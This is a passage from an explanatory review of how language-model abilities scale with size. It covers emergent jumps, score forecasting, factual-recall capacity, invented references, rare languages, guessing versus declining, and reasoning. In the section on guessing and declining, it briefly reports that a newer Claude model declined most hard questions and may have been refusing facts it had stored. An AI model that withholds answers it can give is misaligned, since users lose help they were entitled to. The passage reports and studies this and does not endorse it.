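More recent work has found jumps that don't depend on the scoring. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) tested small models on adding longer numbers than they had trained on. The models differed in their random seed, which determines the random choices made in training. Their results fell into two groups, even on a continuous measure, which suggests that luck decides whether a run acquires the skill. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) found abrupt changes at the same point in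 several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, concludes that the choice of metric explains some of the reported jumps but not all, because researchers have also seen sharp changes in losses on single examples and in models' internal representations.

Much of this evidence concerns changes during a single training run, often of a very small model, rather than differences between a 7-billion-parameter model and a 70-billion-parameter one. Across model sizes, the evidence suggests that scores rise steeply but continuously. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) re-examined four of the tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, using 77 models from 21 families, and found that scores followed smooth sigmoids. With only five models spread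 over several orders of magnitude, a steep sigmoid looks the same as a sudden jump.

Models also acquire skills in a fairly regular order. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, recorded when models reached fixed accuracy levels on many tasks during pretraining. The order was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.81 (1 would mean identical orders), and models usually learned a composite task after its component tasks.

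### Forecasting a large model's score from small ones

If scores follow smooth curves, developers should be able to train a few small models and predict how a large one will do. How well this works depends mostly on whether they want to predict an average score across tests or the score on a single test.

In *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024) trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three collections of text. They predicted the largest model's average error rate over 17 tests using only models trained with at most a twentieth as much computation. The forecasts were wrong by 0.05%, 0.14% and 2.94% of the true error rate on the three collections. Forecasts for four individual tests were wrong by 2% to 82%.

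The average was easier to predict because Gadre and colleagues kept only those of their 46 initial tests on which a model with 154 million parameters beat guessing by at least 10 points. This excluded tests such as MMLU, on which scores stay near chance until models improve considerably. Even then, the accuracy of the prediction depended on including a fairly large model in the fit. Without the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the error rose from 0.05% to 10.64%.

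Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined all 46 tests and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 (39%). On the others, scores got worse as loss fell, went up and down, showed no trend or too much noise, or stayed flat and then rose sharply. Small changes to the set-up also mattered. Scores on Commonsense QA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, were irregular in Gadre's experiments but improved smoothly in another group's, which differed in details such as the number of answer options. Some of the irregular results probably arose because the models were too small or too similar to show a trend. Lourie and colleagues give this explanation for one reading test, where the trend was clear once the models covered a wider range of losses.

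Forecasts also get worse as the gap in training computation between the smaller models and the target model grows. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) predicted how often Pythia's 12-billion-parameter model would solve problems. The predictions were useful only when the largest model used to make them had at least about a hundredth of the target's training computation. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024) predicted the scores of a 32-billion-parameter model from a set of small models that together used 0.45% of its computation. The error was under 3 points on three commonsense tests but higher on the noisier ARC science questions.

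Ruan and colleagues predicted models' scores on one test from their scores on others, without using model size. Three combined measures, roughly general ability, reasoning and programming, captured about 97% of the variation across standard benchmarks. They fitted curves to 47 weaker models and predicted the results of 30 stronger ones. They could often use models that scored barely above chance on the "emergent" tasks to predict where scores on those tasks would rise sharply. Forecasts based on training computation were much worse, because model families differ in how much ability they get from the same computation. They also published predictions before newer models came out, and the predictions held up on models including Meta's Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters.

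A neural network can also replace the formula. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trained one on the score histories of publicly available models. The network's forecasts on 66 tests had an average error of 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for the usual S-shaped curves.

Forecasts of test scores can go out of date. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses about 7,000 model versions from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the highest scores that developers typically reach with a given amount of pretraining computation. Limits based on earlier models held for later ones on four of six tests, with an error of under 2% in the share of models that stayed within them. The limit on mathematics kept rising, so a small model can now reach scores above the limit that earlier data would have set for it.

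Scores near zero are still the main obstacle to predicting how a larger model will score, since they show no trend to extend. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, November 2026) avoided this problem by giving models help, either by revealing part of a worked solution or by letting a stronger model that had seen the solution influence the choice of each token. Scores rose smoothly with the amount of help, even for models that scored near zero without any, and more help had much the same effect as more parameters. The researchers fitted one curve to model size and help together, then used it to predict the score of a larger model with no help.

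The method with hints was tested on the Delphi models, an open suite from Marin Community. Using models trained with at most a thousandth of the largest model's computation, it predicted that model's GSM8K score of 25.9% to within 3 points. A standard curve was 13 points too low, and still 12 too low when it included models with a tenth of the computation. The difference was larger for Qwen2.5 on AIME, a hard maths competition. From the two smallest models, the standard curve predicted nearly 100% for the 32-billion-parameter model, which scored 12%, while the method with hints was off by 3 points. Over all the families and tests, the median error was 4.3 points with hints and 21 without.

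Hints also help compare models that nearly always fail. Seven models scored between 0.06% and 0.81% on AIME, and one attempt per problem with hints ranked them about as accurately as five attempts without them.

The method needs a worked solution for every problem. On the Delphi models, it also needed several training runs at most sizes. With a single run at each size, the average forecasting error rose from 3.3 points to 10.2.

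## Factual recall and what small models do when they do not know

Factual recall means answering from a model's parameters alone, with no document or search tool supplied, and few other abilities depend so directly on size. On a maths problem, revealing part of a worked solution can bring a small model close to a larger one, because the small model can work out the rest. This doesn't help with a fact such as the year a provincial museum opened, which is either stored in the model's parameters or not.

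*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) explains why facts differ from skills. If a museum was founded between 1500 and 2025, its founding year has about 500 possible values, so recording it takes about 9 bits, or nine yes-or-no choices. A better network design can't remove those 9 bits, and each additional museum's year needs its own. A procedure for addition takes a fixed amount of space and works for every sum. Better training can therefore fit more skills into a small model, but there is a limit to how many facts it can add.

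### How much a billion parameters can hold

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models* (a different Li), measured this limit by training models from scratch on biographies of up to 20 million imaginary people. Each biography gave a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and working city. Because they knew exactly how many bits the biographies contained, they could use a model's accuracy to calculate the minimum number of bits it must have stored. Models of many shapes and sizes stored about 2 bits per parameter once each fact had appeared 1,000 times in training. After a little further training, a model could also answer a direct question about someone's birthday.

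At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 1 billion parameters holds 2 billion bits, or 250 megabytes. Each imaginary biography takes about 50 bits. The birth date takes 16, the birth city, university, major and employer take 7 to 8 each, the name and pronoun take a few more, and the working city follows from the employer. The model could therefore store about 40 million biographies if it stored nothing else.

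Less favourable conditions reduce this capacity a great deal:

| Training conditions | Bits per parameter | Biographies in a 1-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Each fact seen 1,000 times | 2 | about 40 million |
| Each fact seen 100 times | 1 | about 20 million |
| Seen 1,000 times, then the model compressed to 4 bits per parameter | 0.7 | about 14 million |
| Seen 100 times, with seven junk tokens for every useful one | 0.05 | about 1 million |

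The bottom row probably best represents rare facts in ordinary web text, most of which isn't encyclopaedic. The loss is much smaller for facts that appear often. Adding a marker at the start of each useful passage also cut the loss from 20-fold to 2-fold. Allen-Zhu and Li compare the marker to a web address at the top of a page, which a model can use to learn what sites are worth storing.

People often compress small models to run them on laptops and phones. The compression row shows that storing each parameter in 8 bits did not measurably reduce capacity, while using 4 bits reduced it by about two thirds. Consistent with this loss, *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) reports that heavily compressed small models still write rare words but can no longer define them.

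Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and English textbooks, about 20 billion words together, contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge, which a 7-billion-parameter model could hold. If the knowledge were spread evenly over those words, Wikipedia alone could account for up to 3 billion bits, more than a 1-billion-parameter model could hold even if it used every parameter for facts.

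In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) estimated a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained GPT-style models on strings of random symbols, which contain no patterns to learn, so any success at predicting them had to come from memory. They measured memory by how much the model shortened a string's encoding. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a 1-billion-parameter model would hold 450 megabytes. The 2-bit figure is the better guide to answering questions, because the models whose capacities they list have at most 6.9 million parameters and a random string isn't a fact that anyone can ask about.

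*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found that models stored only about 0.8 bits per parameter when they had to memorise random labels. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) found that the minimum width a network needed to memorise a dataset perfectly grew only with the logarithm of the dataset's size. If that trend continued, large models would store far more per parameter than small ones, but it can't continue indefinitely because each parameter is only 8, 16 or 32 bits long. Most of these experiments support a capacity roughly proportional to the number of parameters, but the number of bits stored per parameter depends heavily on the set-up.

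### Recall of real facts across 93 models

Li's study uses 1,400 questions about real facts, 200 in each of seven tiers of obscurity. GPT-5 wrote most of the easy questions. The hard ones come from Wikidata, a public database, and from records of computer scientists' publications. Li sorted the questions by testing them on six reference models of increasing ability. A question belongs in tier 3, for example, if a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters answers it correctly and a Qwen2.5 model with 7.6 billion does not. Tier 7 contains the questions that all six missed.

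The table gives scores for three sizes of Google's Gemma 3 and for DeepSeek V3, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion total parameters, of which 37 billion are active.

| Tier and a sample question | Gemma 3 1B | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 27B | DeepSeek V3 671B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Capital of Norway | 81% | 98% | 98% | 99% |
| 2. Composer of the Enigma Variations | 48% | 79% | 98% | 99% |
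| 3. Founding year of Hunan Normal University | 9% | 26% | 64% | 96% |
| 4. First year of the journal *Cancer* | 1% | 7% | 36% | 89% |
| 5. Founding year of Eliot, Maine | 1% | 6% | 15% | 64% |
| 6. Founding year of the Museu da Misericórdia | 1% | 3% | 6% | 23% |
| 7. Where the river Bolshaya Khopa ends | 1% | 13% | 8% | 10% |
| Average | 20% | 33% | 47% | 69% |

The 4-billion-parameter and 27-billion-parameter Gemma models tie on tier 1, differ by 38 points on tier 3 and differ by 3 points on tier 6. Scores on each tier follow an S-shaped curve as model size increases, and the steep part comes at a different size for each tier. A test-maker could therefore make the gap between these two models large or close to zero by choosing how obscure the questions are.

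Averaged over the tiers, the curves add up to nearly a straight line:

score = 24.2 + 15.9 × log₁₀(parameters in billions)

The line predicts a score of 24% for a model with 1 billion parameters, 40% for 10 billion, 56% for 100 billion and 72% for a trillion. Li fitted it to 93 openly downloadable models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, and it accounts for 91% of the variation in their scores. Individual models can be far from the line. When Li estimated each model's size from its score, using a line fitted to the other models, the typical error was a factor of about 1.5, but 28% of the estimates were off by more than a factor of 2.

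For mixture-of-experts models, total parameter count predicts factual recall better than active count, presumably because a fact can be stored in any of the experts. The total count accounted for 67% of the variation in scores, and the active count for only 41%. Qwen3's 30-billion-parameter mixture model, with 3 billion active parameters, scored 44.8%, close to the 46.6% of its dense 32-billion model. In the tests with imaginary biographies, a 32-expert model used 8.8% of its parameters at a time but lost only about a quarter of its capacity. On general tests, Qwen's mixture models matched dense models with about five times as many active parameters.

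Li's method of choosing questions favours large models. Li dropped any question that a smaller reference model answered correctly and a larger one missed, which removed about 15% of the candidates. Some of those questions were surely ambiguous, but the filter would also have removed questions about facts that a small model stored and a large one didn't. Li refitted the line without each model in turn to check that no single model determined it, but used the same questions each time, so this check doesn't address the bias.

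SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions from OpenAI, is a better check because Li's filter did not select its questions. Li compared developers' published scores with model size, which accounted for 90% of the variation on SimpleQA, 71% on MMLU and 52% on GPQA, a graduate-level science test. The SimpleQA result rests on only ten models, and the best current models are nearing the top of the scale. Still, it supports the idea that scores on pure recall tests track model size more closely than scores on exams that mix recall with reasoning.

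### Why the rare facts go first

A model's recall of a fact depends on how often the fact appears in the training text as well as on the model's capacity to store it. In 2023 Kandpal and colleagues found that models answered questions more accurately when more training documents mentioned the subject. According to Li, they also showed that within the BLOOM family of models, accuracy on rare facts rose almost linearly with the logarithm of model size. Longer training can't easily make up for a small model's size on rare facts, because they remain rare in the text.

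Recall depends on how often the training text states the particular fact, and a famous subject can have obscure details. On Li's Wikidata questions about prominent subjects, models got 73% of names right but only 47% of founding years. For obscure subjects, the figures were 30% and 26%. A famous bridge may appear in thousands of documents, few of which give the year it opened. Models did better on the founding years of journals than the journals' prominence would suggest, though, which Li attributes to the many bibliographies that list titles and dates.

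Models also recognise prominent people more often. Computer scientists with fewer than 100 citations were recognised 7% of the time on average, and those with over 10,000 citations 59% of the time, but citations and a related index explained only about 35% of the differences in recognition between researchers. Li's audit, which covered only 20 people, suggests that models know an author of popular software better than an equally cited author without any, since tutorials and documentation repeat the software author's name.

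### Dispute over the first version

Li also used the line in reverse to estimate the size of closed models from their scores. The first version of the paper estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had 9.7 trillion parameters. Two outside researchers reran the code and found that this figure depended on an undisclosed scoring choice.

In that version, a correct answer earned one point and a wrong answer lost one. A model that got 6% of a tier right and 90% wrong should have scored −84% on it. Li wrote that such negative scores counted in full, but the code raised them to zero. This raised small models' scores most, because they gave the most wrong answers, and so flattened the line. On a flatter line, a high score corresponds to a much larger model.

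The researchers also flagged 131 of the 1,400 questions, about 9%, as ambiguous or wrong. Some asked about a scientist who shared a name with another scientist, and one had an outdated answer for the highest peak in Bangladesh. After they corrected both problems, the estimate for GPT-5.5 fell from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion. They offered the lower figure as evidence that the estimates were too sensitive to the scoring, not as the model's true size.

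Without the artificial floor, size still accounted for about 82% of the variation in recall, down from 92%. Recall at a given size still showed no improvement from one generation of models to the next. Total parameters kept their advantage over active parameters, but it looked smaller. The active counts of the mixture-of-experts models fall in a narrow band, mostly 10 to 40 billion, which makes any correlation with them look weak. Estimating a model's size from its active count gave a typical error only about 13% larger than using the total.

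Li accepted the criticisms and said that AI agents had generated the paper, code and questions in about four days, with no outside review before release. Li also said the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models. The revised paper removes 89 faulty questions, stops penalising wrong answers, and replaces single estimates with ranges. Its estimate for GPT-5.5 is now 1.5 to 15 trillion parameters, a range too wide to be of much use. The comparison among open models is more reliable because their sizes are public.

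### Invented references

Scholarly references are a convenient test of recall because anyone can look up whether a paper exists. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked 38 models for ten references on each of 24 topics. The topics ranged from "energy", with 8.6 million works in the OpenAlex catalogue, to "school dropout prevention in rural areas", with 32. An automated service, SourceVerify, compared each reference's title, authors, year, venue and identifier with catalogue entries. Each reference received a score from 0 to 1 based on these matches and its relevance to the topic.

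Smith co-founded SourceVerify, so the other four authors handled the validation. The service's results matched 94% of 301 human ratings. It never accepted an invented reference as real, and all its errors were failures to confirm real papers.

Smith and colleagues fitted a formula to 16 dense models with 1 to 405 billion parameters:

quality = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = 1.48 × log₁₀P + 0.46 × log₁₀S − 5.19

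Here P is the number of parameters in billions, and S is the number of catalogued works on the topic, a stand-in for how much the training text says about it. The formula gives these scores for three of their topics:

| Topic (catalogued works) | 1 billion parameters | 10 billion | 100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change (1.2 million) | 0.08 | 0.29 | 0.64 |
| Voter turnout (10,283) | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.41 |
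| School dropout prevention in rural areas (32) | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.18 |

The formula predicts the same gain in quality from ten times as many parameters as from about 1,600 times as much literature on the topic. That ratio is hard to interpret because a larger literature contains more papers to learn as well as more mentions of each one. Smith and colleagues compared existing models instead of varying the training text, so they can't show that more text on a topic would cause better recall. The shape of the formula fits the idea that facts interfere with each other when a network stores them in overlapping directions, but it doesn't rule out other explanations.

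Size alone accounts for 42% of the variation in scores across the 16 models, and size and topic together account for 60%. Within a single family, a straight line against the logarithm of size explains 74% to 94%, though each family has only three to six models. Scores differ widely between families. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters scored 0.32, while Gemma 3 with 27 billion scored 0.22 and Qwen3 with 8 billion scored 0.05. Training data and post-training can evidently outweigh a threefold difference in size, at least for academic references.

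Small models have mostly learned what a reference looks like, and they often repeat the same names and titles when asked for one. Llama 3.2, with 1 billion parameters, produced 215 references, of which 22 were verifiable. Eight of its nine political science references were the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years. Qwen3 8B used just 62 first-author surnames across 236 references, and "Smith" appeared under all 24 topics.

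Larger models make subtler errors, such as a real paper with the wrong year or journal. The share of references that were fully verified was 30% for Llama 3.1 8B, 63% for the 70B model and 72% for the 405B model. Larger models also correctly recalled more obscure papers, with a median of 806 citations for the 405B model and 2,419 for the 8B model. The references a small model gets right are therefore likely to be the ones a reader could most easily have found without it.

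Even the largest open model Smith and colleagues tested, DeepSeek V4 Pro with 1.6 trillion total parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change but 0.43 on rural school dropout. They estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to reach 0.90 on the rural topic, while the rounded coefficients above give about 33 trillion. Both figures are far beyond the sizes used to fit the formula. Building a model that large to recall a few papers on rural schools would be far too expensive, so the practical remedy is to supply the documents.

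### Languages that are rare in the training text

Rare languages show a similar pattern, although the best evidence here concerns grammar instead of facts. Chen and Jumelet (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, tested models on pairs of sentences in 101 languages, one grammatical and one with a single wrong inflection. A model passes a pair if it assigns the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing gives 50%. Chen and Jumelet grouped the languages by how much text each has in Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages.

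| Amount of web text | TinyAya base, 3.35 billion parameters | Gemma 4 base, 31 billion parameters | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most (7 languages, such as English and Russian) | 97.6% | 98.9% | 1.3 |
| High (38 languages, such as Dutch and Turkish) | 88.0% | 97.8% | 9.8 |
| Middle (20 languages, such as Welsh and Breton) | 74.1% | 88.2% | 14.1 |
| Least (36 languages, such as Abkhaz and Gothic) | 62.1% | 68.6% | 6.5 |

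The gap is widest in the middle groups of languages, such as Welsh, because both models have enough text to learn English grammar and neither has enough to learn Gothic grammar. A test in English therefore understates what a Welsh speaker loses by using the smaller model. TinyAya's developer designed it for broad language coverage, so an ordinary model of that size might do worse in the middle groups. The models also come from different developers, so the gap can't be attributed entirely to size.

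### Guessing and declining

When a model lacks a fact, it can give a wrong answer or say that it doesn't know. Both get zero on Li's main score, but a user who believes a wrong answer is worse off than one who gets no answer. In Li's results, which of the two a model does depends mostly on how its developer trained it.

The table covers two model families. The scores in the last column are calculated from Li's published results, with one point subtracted for each wrong answer and negative scores kept. OpenAI hasn't published the sizes of the GPT-5 models, but nano is the smallest and cheapest, followed by mini.

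| Model | Correct | Wrong | Score with wrong answers at −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 20% | 77% | −57 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 33% | 64% | −31 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 40% | 58% | −18 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 47% | 53% | −7 |
| GPT-5 nano | 46% | 4% | 42 |
| GPT-5 mini | 56% | 2% | 53 |
| GPT-5 | 76% | 10% | 66 |

Gemma 3 27B and GPT-5 nano get almost the same share of questions right. On nearly all the rest, Gemma gives a wrong answer while nano declines to answer. When nano does answer, it's right about nine times in ten, compared with slightly under half the time for Gemma.

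The penalty widens the gap between the smallest and largest Gemma 3 models in the table from 26 points to 50, because the small model gives more wrong answers. It narrows the gap between GPT-5 nano and GPT-5 from 30 points to 24, because GPT-5 attempts more hard questions and gets more of them wrong. On tier 6, GPT-5 was wrong 26% of the time and nano 1% of the time. Neither scoring rule is neutral. Without a penalty, guessing can only raise a model's score, while declining to answer earns nothing.

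The penalty for a wrong answer determines how confident a model should be before it answers. If a wrong answer loses w points, a guess with probability p of being right earns p − (1 − p)w points on average, which is positive only when p is above w/(1 + w). This threshold is 50% for a one-point penalty and 20% for a quarter-point penalty. To apply any threshold reliably, a model must be calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right.

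Across Li's 93 open models, the penalty changes the apparent value of size considerably, provided that negative scores stand:

| Cost of a wrong answer | Points gained per tenfold increase in size | Variation that size accounts for |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.9 | 91% |
| 0.25 | 19.3 | 93% |
| 0.5 | 22.7 | 91% |
| 1 | 29.5 | 83% |
| 2 | 43.2 | 72% |

With a one-point penalty, a tenfold increase in size raises the score nearly twice as much as it does without one. But the line fits worse, because the score mixes what a model has stored with how readily it guesses. Raising negative tier scores to zero hides nearly all of this effect, and the gain stays at about 16 points whatever the penalty.

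A small model can learn to decline questions it cannot answer. On tier 5, Llama 3.2 1B got practically nothing right, but it gave wrong answers only 6% of the time. Hugging Face's 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM2 got 6% right and 94% wrong. The two models had stored about equally little knowledge, so the difference must come mainly from how their developers trained them.

Larger models still seem better at telling which facts they know. Across all tiers, Llama 3.2 was wrong on 15% of questions at 1 billion parameters and 8% at 3 billion. Llama 3.1 was wrong on 6% at 8 billion and 5% at 70 billion, even though it attempted many more questions. The 1-billion model's errors were concentrated on moderately familiar facts, with wrong answers on 8% of tier 1, 42% of tier 3 and 4% of tier 7. It is apparently easier for a model to decline a question about a completely unfamiliar name than about one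 it has seen a few times.

Developers also change this behaviour between releases. GPT-4.1 mini rarely declined, while GPT-5 mini declined most of the questions it couldn't answer. GPT-5.4 mini guessed more again and got 47% of tier 6 questions wrong, compared with 3% for GPT-5 mini. A comparison of two small models from different releases may therefore measure a change in policy more than a change in knowledge.

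Refusals can also hide facts that a model has stored. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51% on Li's questions, while the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 73%. On tier 5, Sonnet 4 declined to answer 85% of the questions and 3.7 Sonnet declined 15%. Li thinks most of the difference in scores comes from refusals, but can't prove that the newer model still has the facts. If Li is right, refusals may also explain part of the gap between GPT-5 and its smaller versions.

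The results for the Hermes models, which are 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama with different post-training, are a clearer hint. Two scored only 46% and 52% on Li's questions, about what the line predicts for models with 22 and 58 billion parameters, and they gave almost no wrong answers on the hard tiers. Yet a Hermes version of Llama 3.1 405B scored 0.70 in Smith and colleagues' test, the highest of the 16 dense models.

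The prompts probably explain much of this. Li asked about computer scientists and told the model to say so if it didn't recognise the name. Smith and colleagues asked for ten references and told the model to add no commentary, which left little room to decline. GPT-5 nano declined about half of Li's questions but only one of Smith and colleagues' 24 topics. It scored 0.43 overall on their test, above every Gemma and Qwen model with 32 billion parameters or fewer.

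## Multi-step reasoning

Size probably matters less for reasoning than for recalling facts, because a model can often solve a maths problem it has never seen. Reasoning scores also depend on how much a model writes before it answers and on how its developer trained it, and either factor can outweigh a large difference in size.

### Ten attempts at every question

Lin and Huang (2026), in *Where Larger Models Excel*, compared two pairs of models that write out their reasoning before answering. The Qwen3 pair has 8 and 32 billion parameters, and the GPT-OSS pair, OpenAI's openly downloadable mixture-of-experts models, has about 20 and 120 billion in total. Each model attempted 2,919 questions ten times. The larger Qwen3 model averaged 65.8% and the smaller 59.4%, a gap of 6.4 points. The gap between the GPT-OSS models was 7.4 points.

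| Subject (questions) | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 32B | Gap | GPT-OSS 20B | GPT-OSS 120B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (748) | 64.3% | 68.4% | 4.1 | 62.1% | 71.2% | 9.0 |
| Physics (322) | 55.6% | 62.9% | 7.4 | 62.9% | 64.7% | 1.8 |
| Chemistry (249) | 62.2% | 73.2% | 11.0 | 50.6% | 68.0% | 17.4 |
| Programming (1,600) | 55.3% | 58.6% | 3.3 | 62.4% | 63.7% | 1.3 |

The overall averages weight the four subjects equally, so the 249 chemistry questions count as much as the 1,600 programming questions. Chemistry accounts for more than half of the GPT-OSS gap. Without it, the gaps shrink to 4.9 points for Qwen3 and 4.0 for GPT-OSS.

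Some of the chemistry gap probably comes from a difference in knowledge, since chemistry questions often depend on knowing how particular compounds react. On GPQA, a graduate-level science exam, the two GPT-OSS models scored 92% and 95% on the physics questions but 44% and 66% on the chemistry questions. A difference in general reasoning ability would be unlikely to produce a large gap in chemistry and almost none in physics.

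### What the larger models did differently

To study the differences, Lin and Huang kept only questions on which the larger model succeeded at least 60 percentage points more often, for example nine times out of ten against the smaller model's three. This left 115 questions for Qwen3 and 106 for GPT-OSS, each under 4% of the 2,919 total. Luck can explain few of these, since gaps that large would appear on only about 17 questions if both models had a 50% chance on every question.

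Google's Gemini 3 Pro then compared the two models' written reasoning on these questions and listed reasons for the larger model's success. The researchers removed near-duplicates, which left almost 3,800 short descriptions, and grouped these by similarity. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 named the groups.

The most common theme was what Lin and Huang call constraint-guided reasoning, which means turning a problem into conditions, using them to eliminate possibilities, and checking intermediate results against them. The larger models did this more often, while the smaller models relied more on trial and error. As an invented example, suppose a problem asks whether a square number can end in 7. The last digit of a square depends only on the last digit of the number being squared, so checking ten cases rules out 7. Trying 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on would never settle the question.

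On programming questions, the larger models more reliably updated every variable after each operation and produced output in the exact format required. The smaller models usually made their first mistake when translating the problem into mathematical or logical terms or carrying out the steps. A small model also tended to go wrong at the same stage each time it attempted a question, which suggests a lasting weakness rather than random slips.

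These descriptions are plausible, but the method made them more likely. Gemini was told which model was right and asked for two to five reasons why it succeeded, each phrased as a universal reasoning skill. GPT-5.2 was told to remove subject-specific details. Themes that recur across subjects are therefore partly a result of these instructions. The list of stages at which a model could fail had no entry for a missing fact, even though 27 of the questions in each set were about chemistry.

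A fairer test would hide which model had won and include questions on which the smaller model won by the same margin, because Gemini might have found equally convincing strengths in the smaller model's reasoning. Without that comparison, the study is stronger evidence of where larger models have a stable advantage than of why they have it.

### Long chains of simple steps

Another explanation for the gap is that small errors accumulate. In the earlier arithmetic, a 4-point difference per step became 46 points over 20 steps. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (Islam, Ameen and Hamid, 2026) tested the effect of chain length directly by giving 16 open models rules such as "if X0 then X1, if X1 then X2" and asking whether the last item was true. The items had random, meaningless names, and the chains had up to 128 steps, with 20 trials at each length.

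Most models stayed at or near 100% even at 128 steps. The lowest scores were 70% for an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and 85% for a 14-billion-parameter one. All five of the smaller models trained to give short answers, including Phi-4 Mini with 3.8 billion parameters, scored 100%. If errors at each step were independent, scoring even 95% over 128 steps would require about 99.96% accuracy per step.

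The correct answer to all of these questions was "True", so a model that ignored the rules and always answered "True" would also have scored 100%. The test should have included some chains with a missing link.

In another part of the test, a five-step chain came with a statement that contradicted one of its middle steps, and the correct answer was "Indeterminate". The seven models trained to give short answers, including two with 24 and 27 billion parameters, scored between 0% and 0.3%, usually answering "True". Their instructions didn't say how to handle conflicting rules, so the low scores may reflect how they interpreted the question. Still, these models scored nearly perfectly when the answer was "True" and near zero when it wasn't, which is weak evidence that they followed the chains.

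The nine models trained to reason at length did better on contradictions, scoring 8% to 73%, but size didn't predict which did best. An 8-billion-parameter model and GPT-OSS 20B both scored 72.5%, ahead of two 14-billion-parameter models at about 50%.

A third set of trials placed a four-step chain among irrelevant rules. The 24- and 27-billion-parameter models still scored 100% with 128 of them, while Llama 3.1 8B fell to 90% with 32 and Phi-4 Mini to 80% with 128. Some other small models also did well, so larger models have at most a modest advantage in ignoring irrelevant rules.

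### Size against training

*Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 open models, most with 2 to 30 billion parameters, on 24 benchmarks, 8 classed as mainly tests of knowledge and 16 as mainly tests of reasoning. Within a model family, knowledge scores rose more consistently with size than reasoning scores, which often gained less at the larger sizes.

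The pattern is weaker in the published scores than in the chart. The table shows averages calculated from those scores, for runs in which the prompt told the model to reason step by step.

| Models | Knowledge average | Reasoning average |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 4B to 27B | 58% to 71% | 54% to 67% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B to 14B | 57% to 79% | 54% to 65% |

Gemma 3 gains about 13 points on both the knowledge and reasoning averages. The chart in the paper makes the knowledge gain look nearly twice as large because it rescales each kind of score to run from 0 for the worst result to 1 for the best. The knowledge averages span about 33 points and the reasoning averages about 59, so 13 points fill more of the knowledge scale.

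Qwen2.5's knowledge gain is twice as large as its reasoning gain, but three of the ten knowledge scores come from one benchmark, HaluEval, in which a model judges whether a text contains invented information. Qwen2.5 gained about 40 points on each of the three. Without them, its knowledge gain is about 13 points, close to its reasoning gain of 11. The tests of obscure facts in the previous section, where size accounted for 91% of the variation across 93 models, are therefore stronger evidence for the broad claim that size matters more for facts than for reasoning.

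In one test of reasoning, model size accounted for only 9%. Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, had models and people play a game with four buttons, one of which lights up red 90% of the time and the others 50%. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, with some unavailable in each round, and then names the biased one. Guessing succeeds 25% of the time, people about 61%, and the best possible strategy 68%.

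Guiomar and colleagues found that the type of training alone accounted for 86% of the variation in success among 19 open models. Adding model size raised the figure only to 89%. Their published results imply that an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 succeeded about 53% of the time, compared with about 33% for the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

"Type of training" separates models trained for extended reasoning, models that wrote a chain of thought of up to 500 tokens, and base configurations that had to answer with a single token. The 86% therefore reflects both how developers trained the models and how much the models could write before answering. It also comes from one small game that requires almost no knowledge. Size would surely matter more in a similar regression on graduate-level chemistry.

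### Chain of thought at different sizes

A chain of thought is intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its final answer. A model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so it can do very little before an immediate answer. Writing out the steps gives it more computation and lets it reuse intermediate results. A larger model can do more computation per token, so it should be able to solve more of a problem without writing out steps.

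MathQA, a set of multiple-choice word problems, shows roughly this pattern. In tests by Wang and colleagues, Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters scored 26% under the standard prompt and 74% when told to reason step by step. The 27-billion model went from 47% to 85%. Step-by-step reasoning narrowed the gap from 21 points to 12, but the ratio of the small model's errors to the large one's rose from 1.4 to 1.8.

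Instructing models to reason step by step raised the average score on the reasoning tests for 14 of the 16 models, but the average on the knowledge tests for only 9. The instruction lowered the score of Gemma 7B, released in early 2024, from 81% to 58% on easy school science questions.

Size doesn't always determine which models benefit from step-by-step reasoning. On MathQA, Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters scored 78% under the standard prompt, while the 14-billion model scored only 49%. With step-by-step reasoning, they scored 77% and 85%. The larger model was better at the problems, but its score under the standard prompt didn't reflect this, probably because it answered without working through them.

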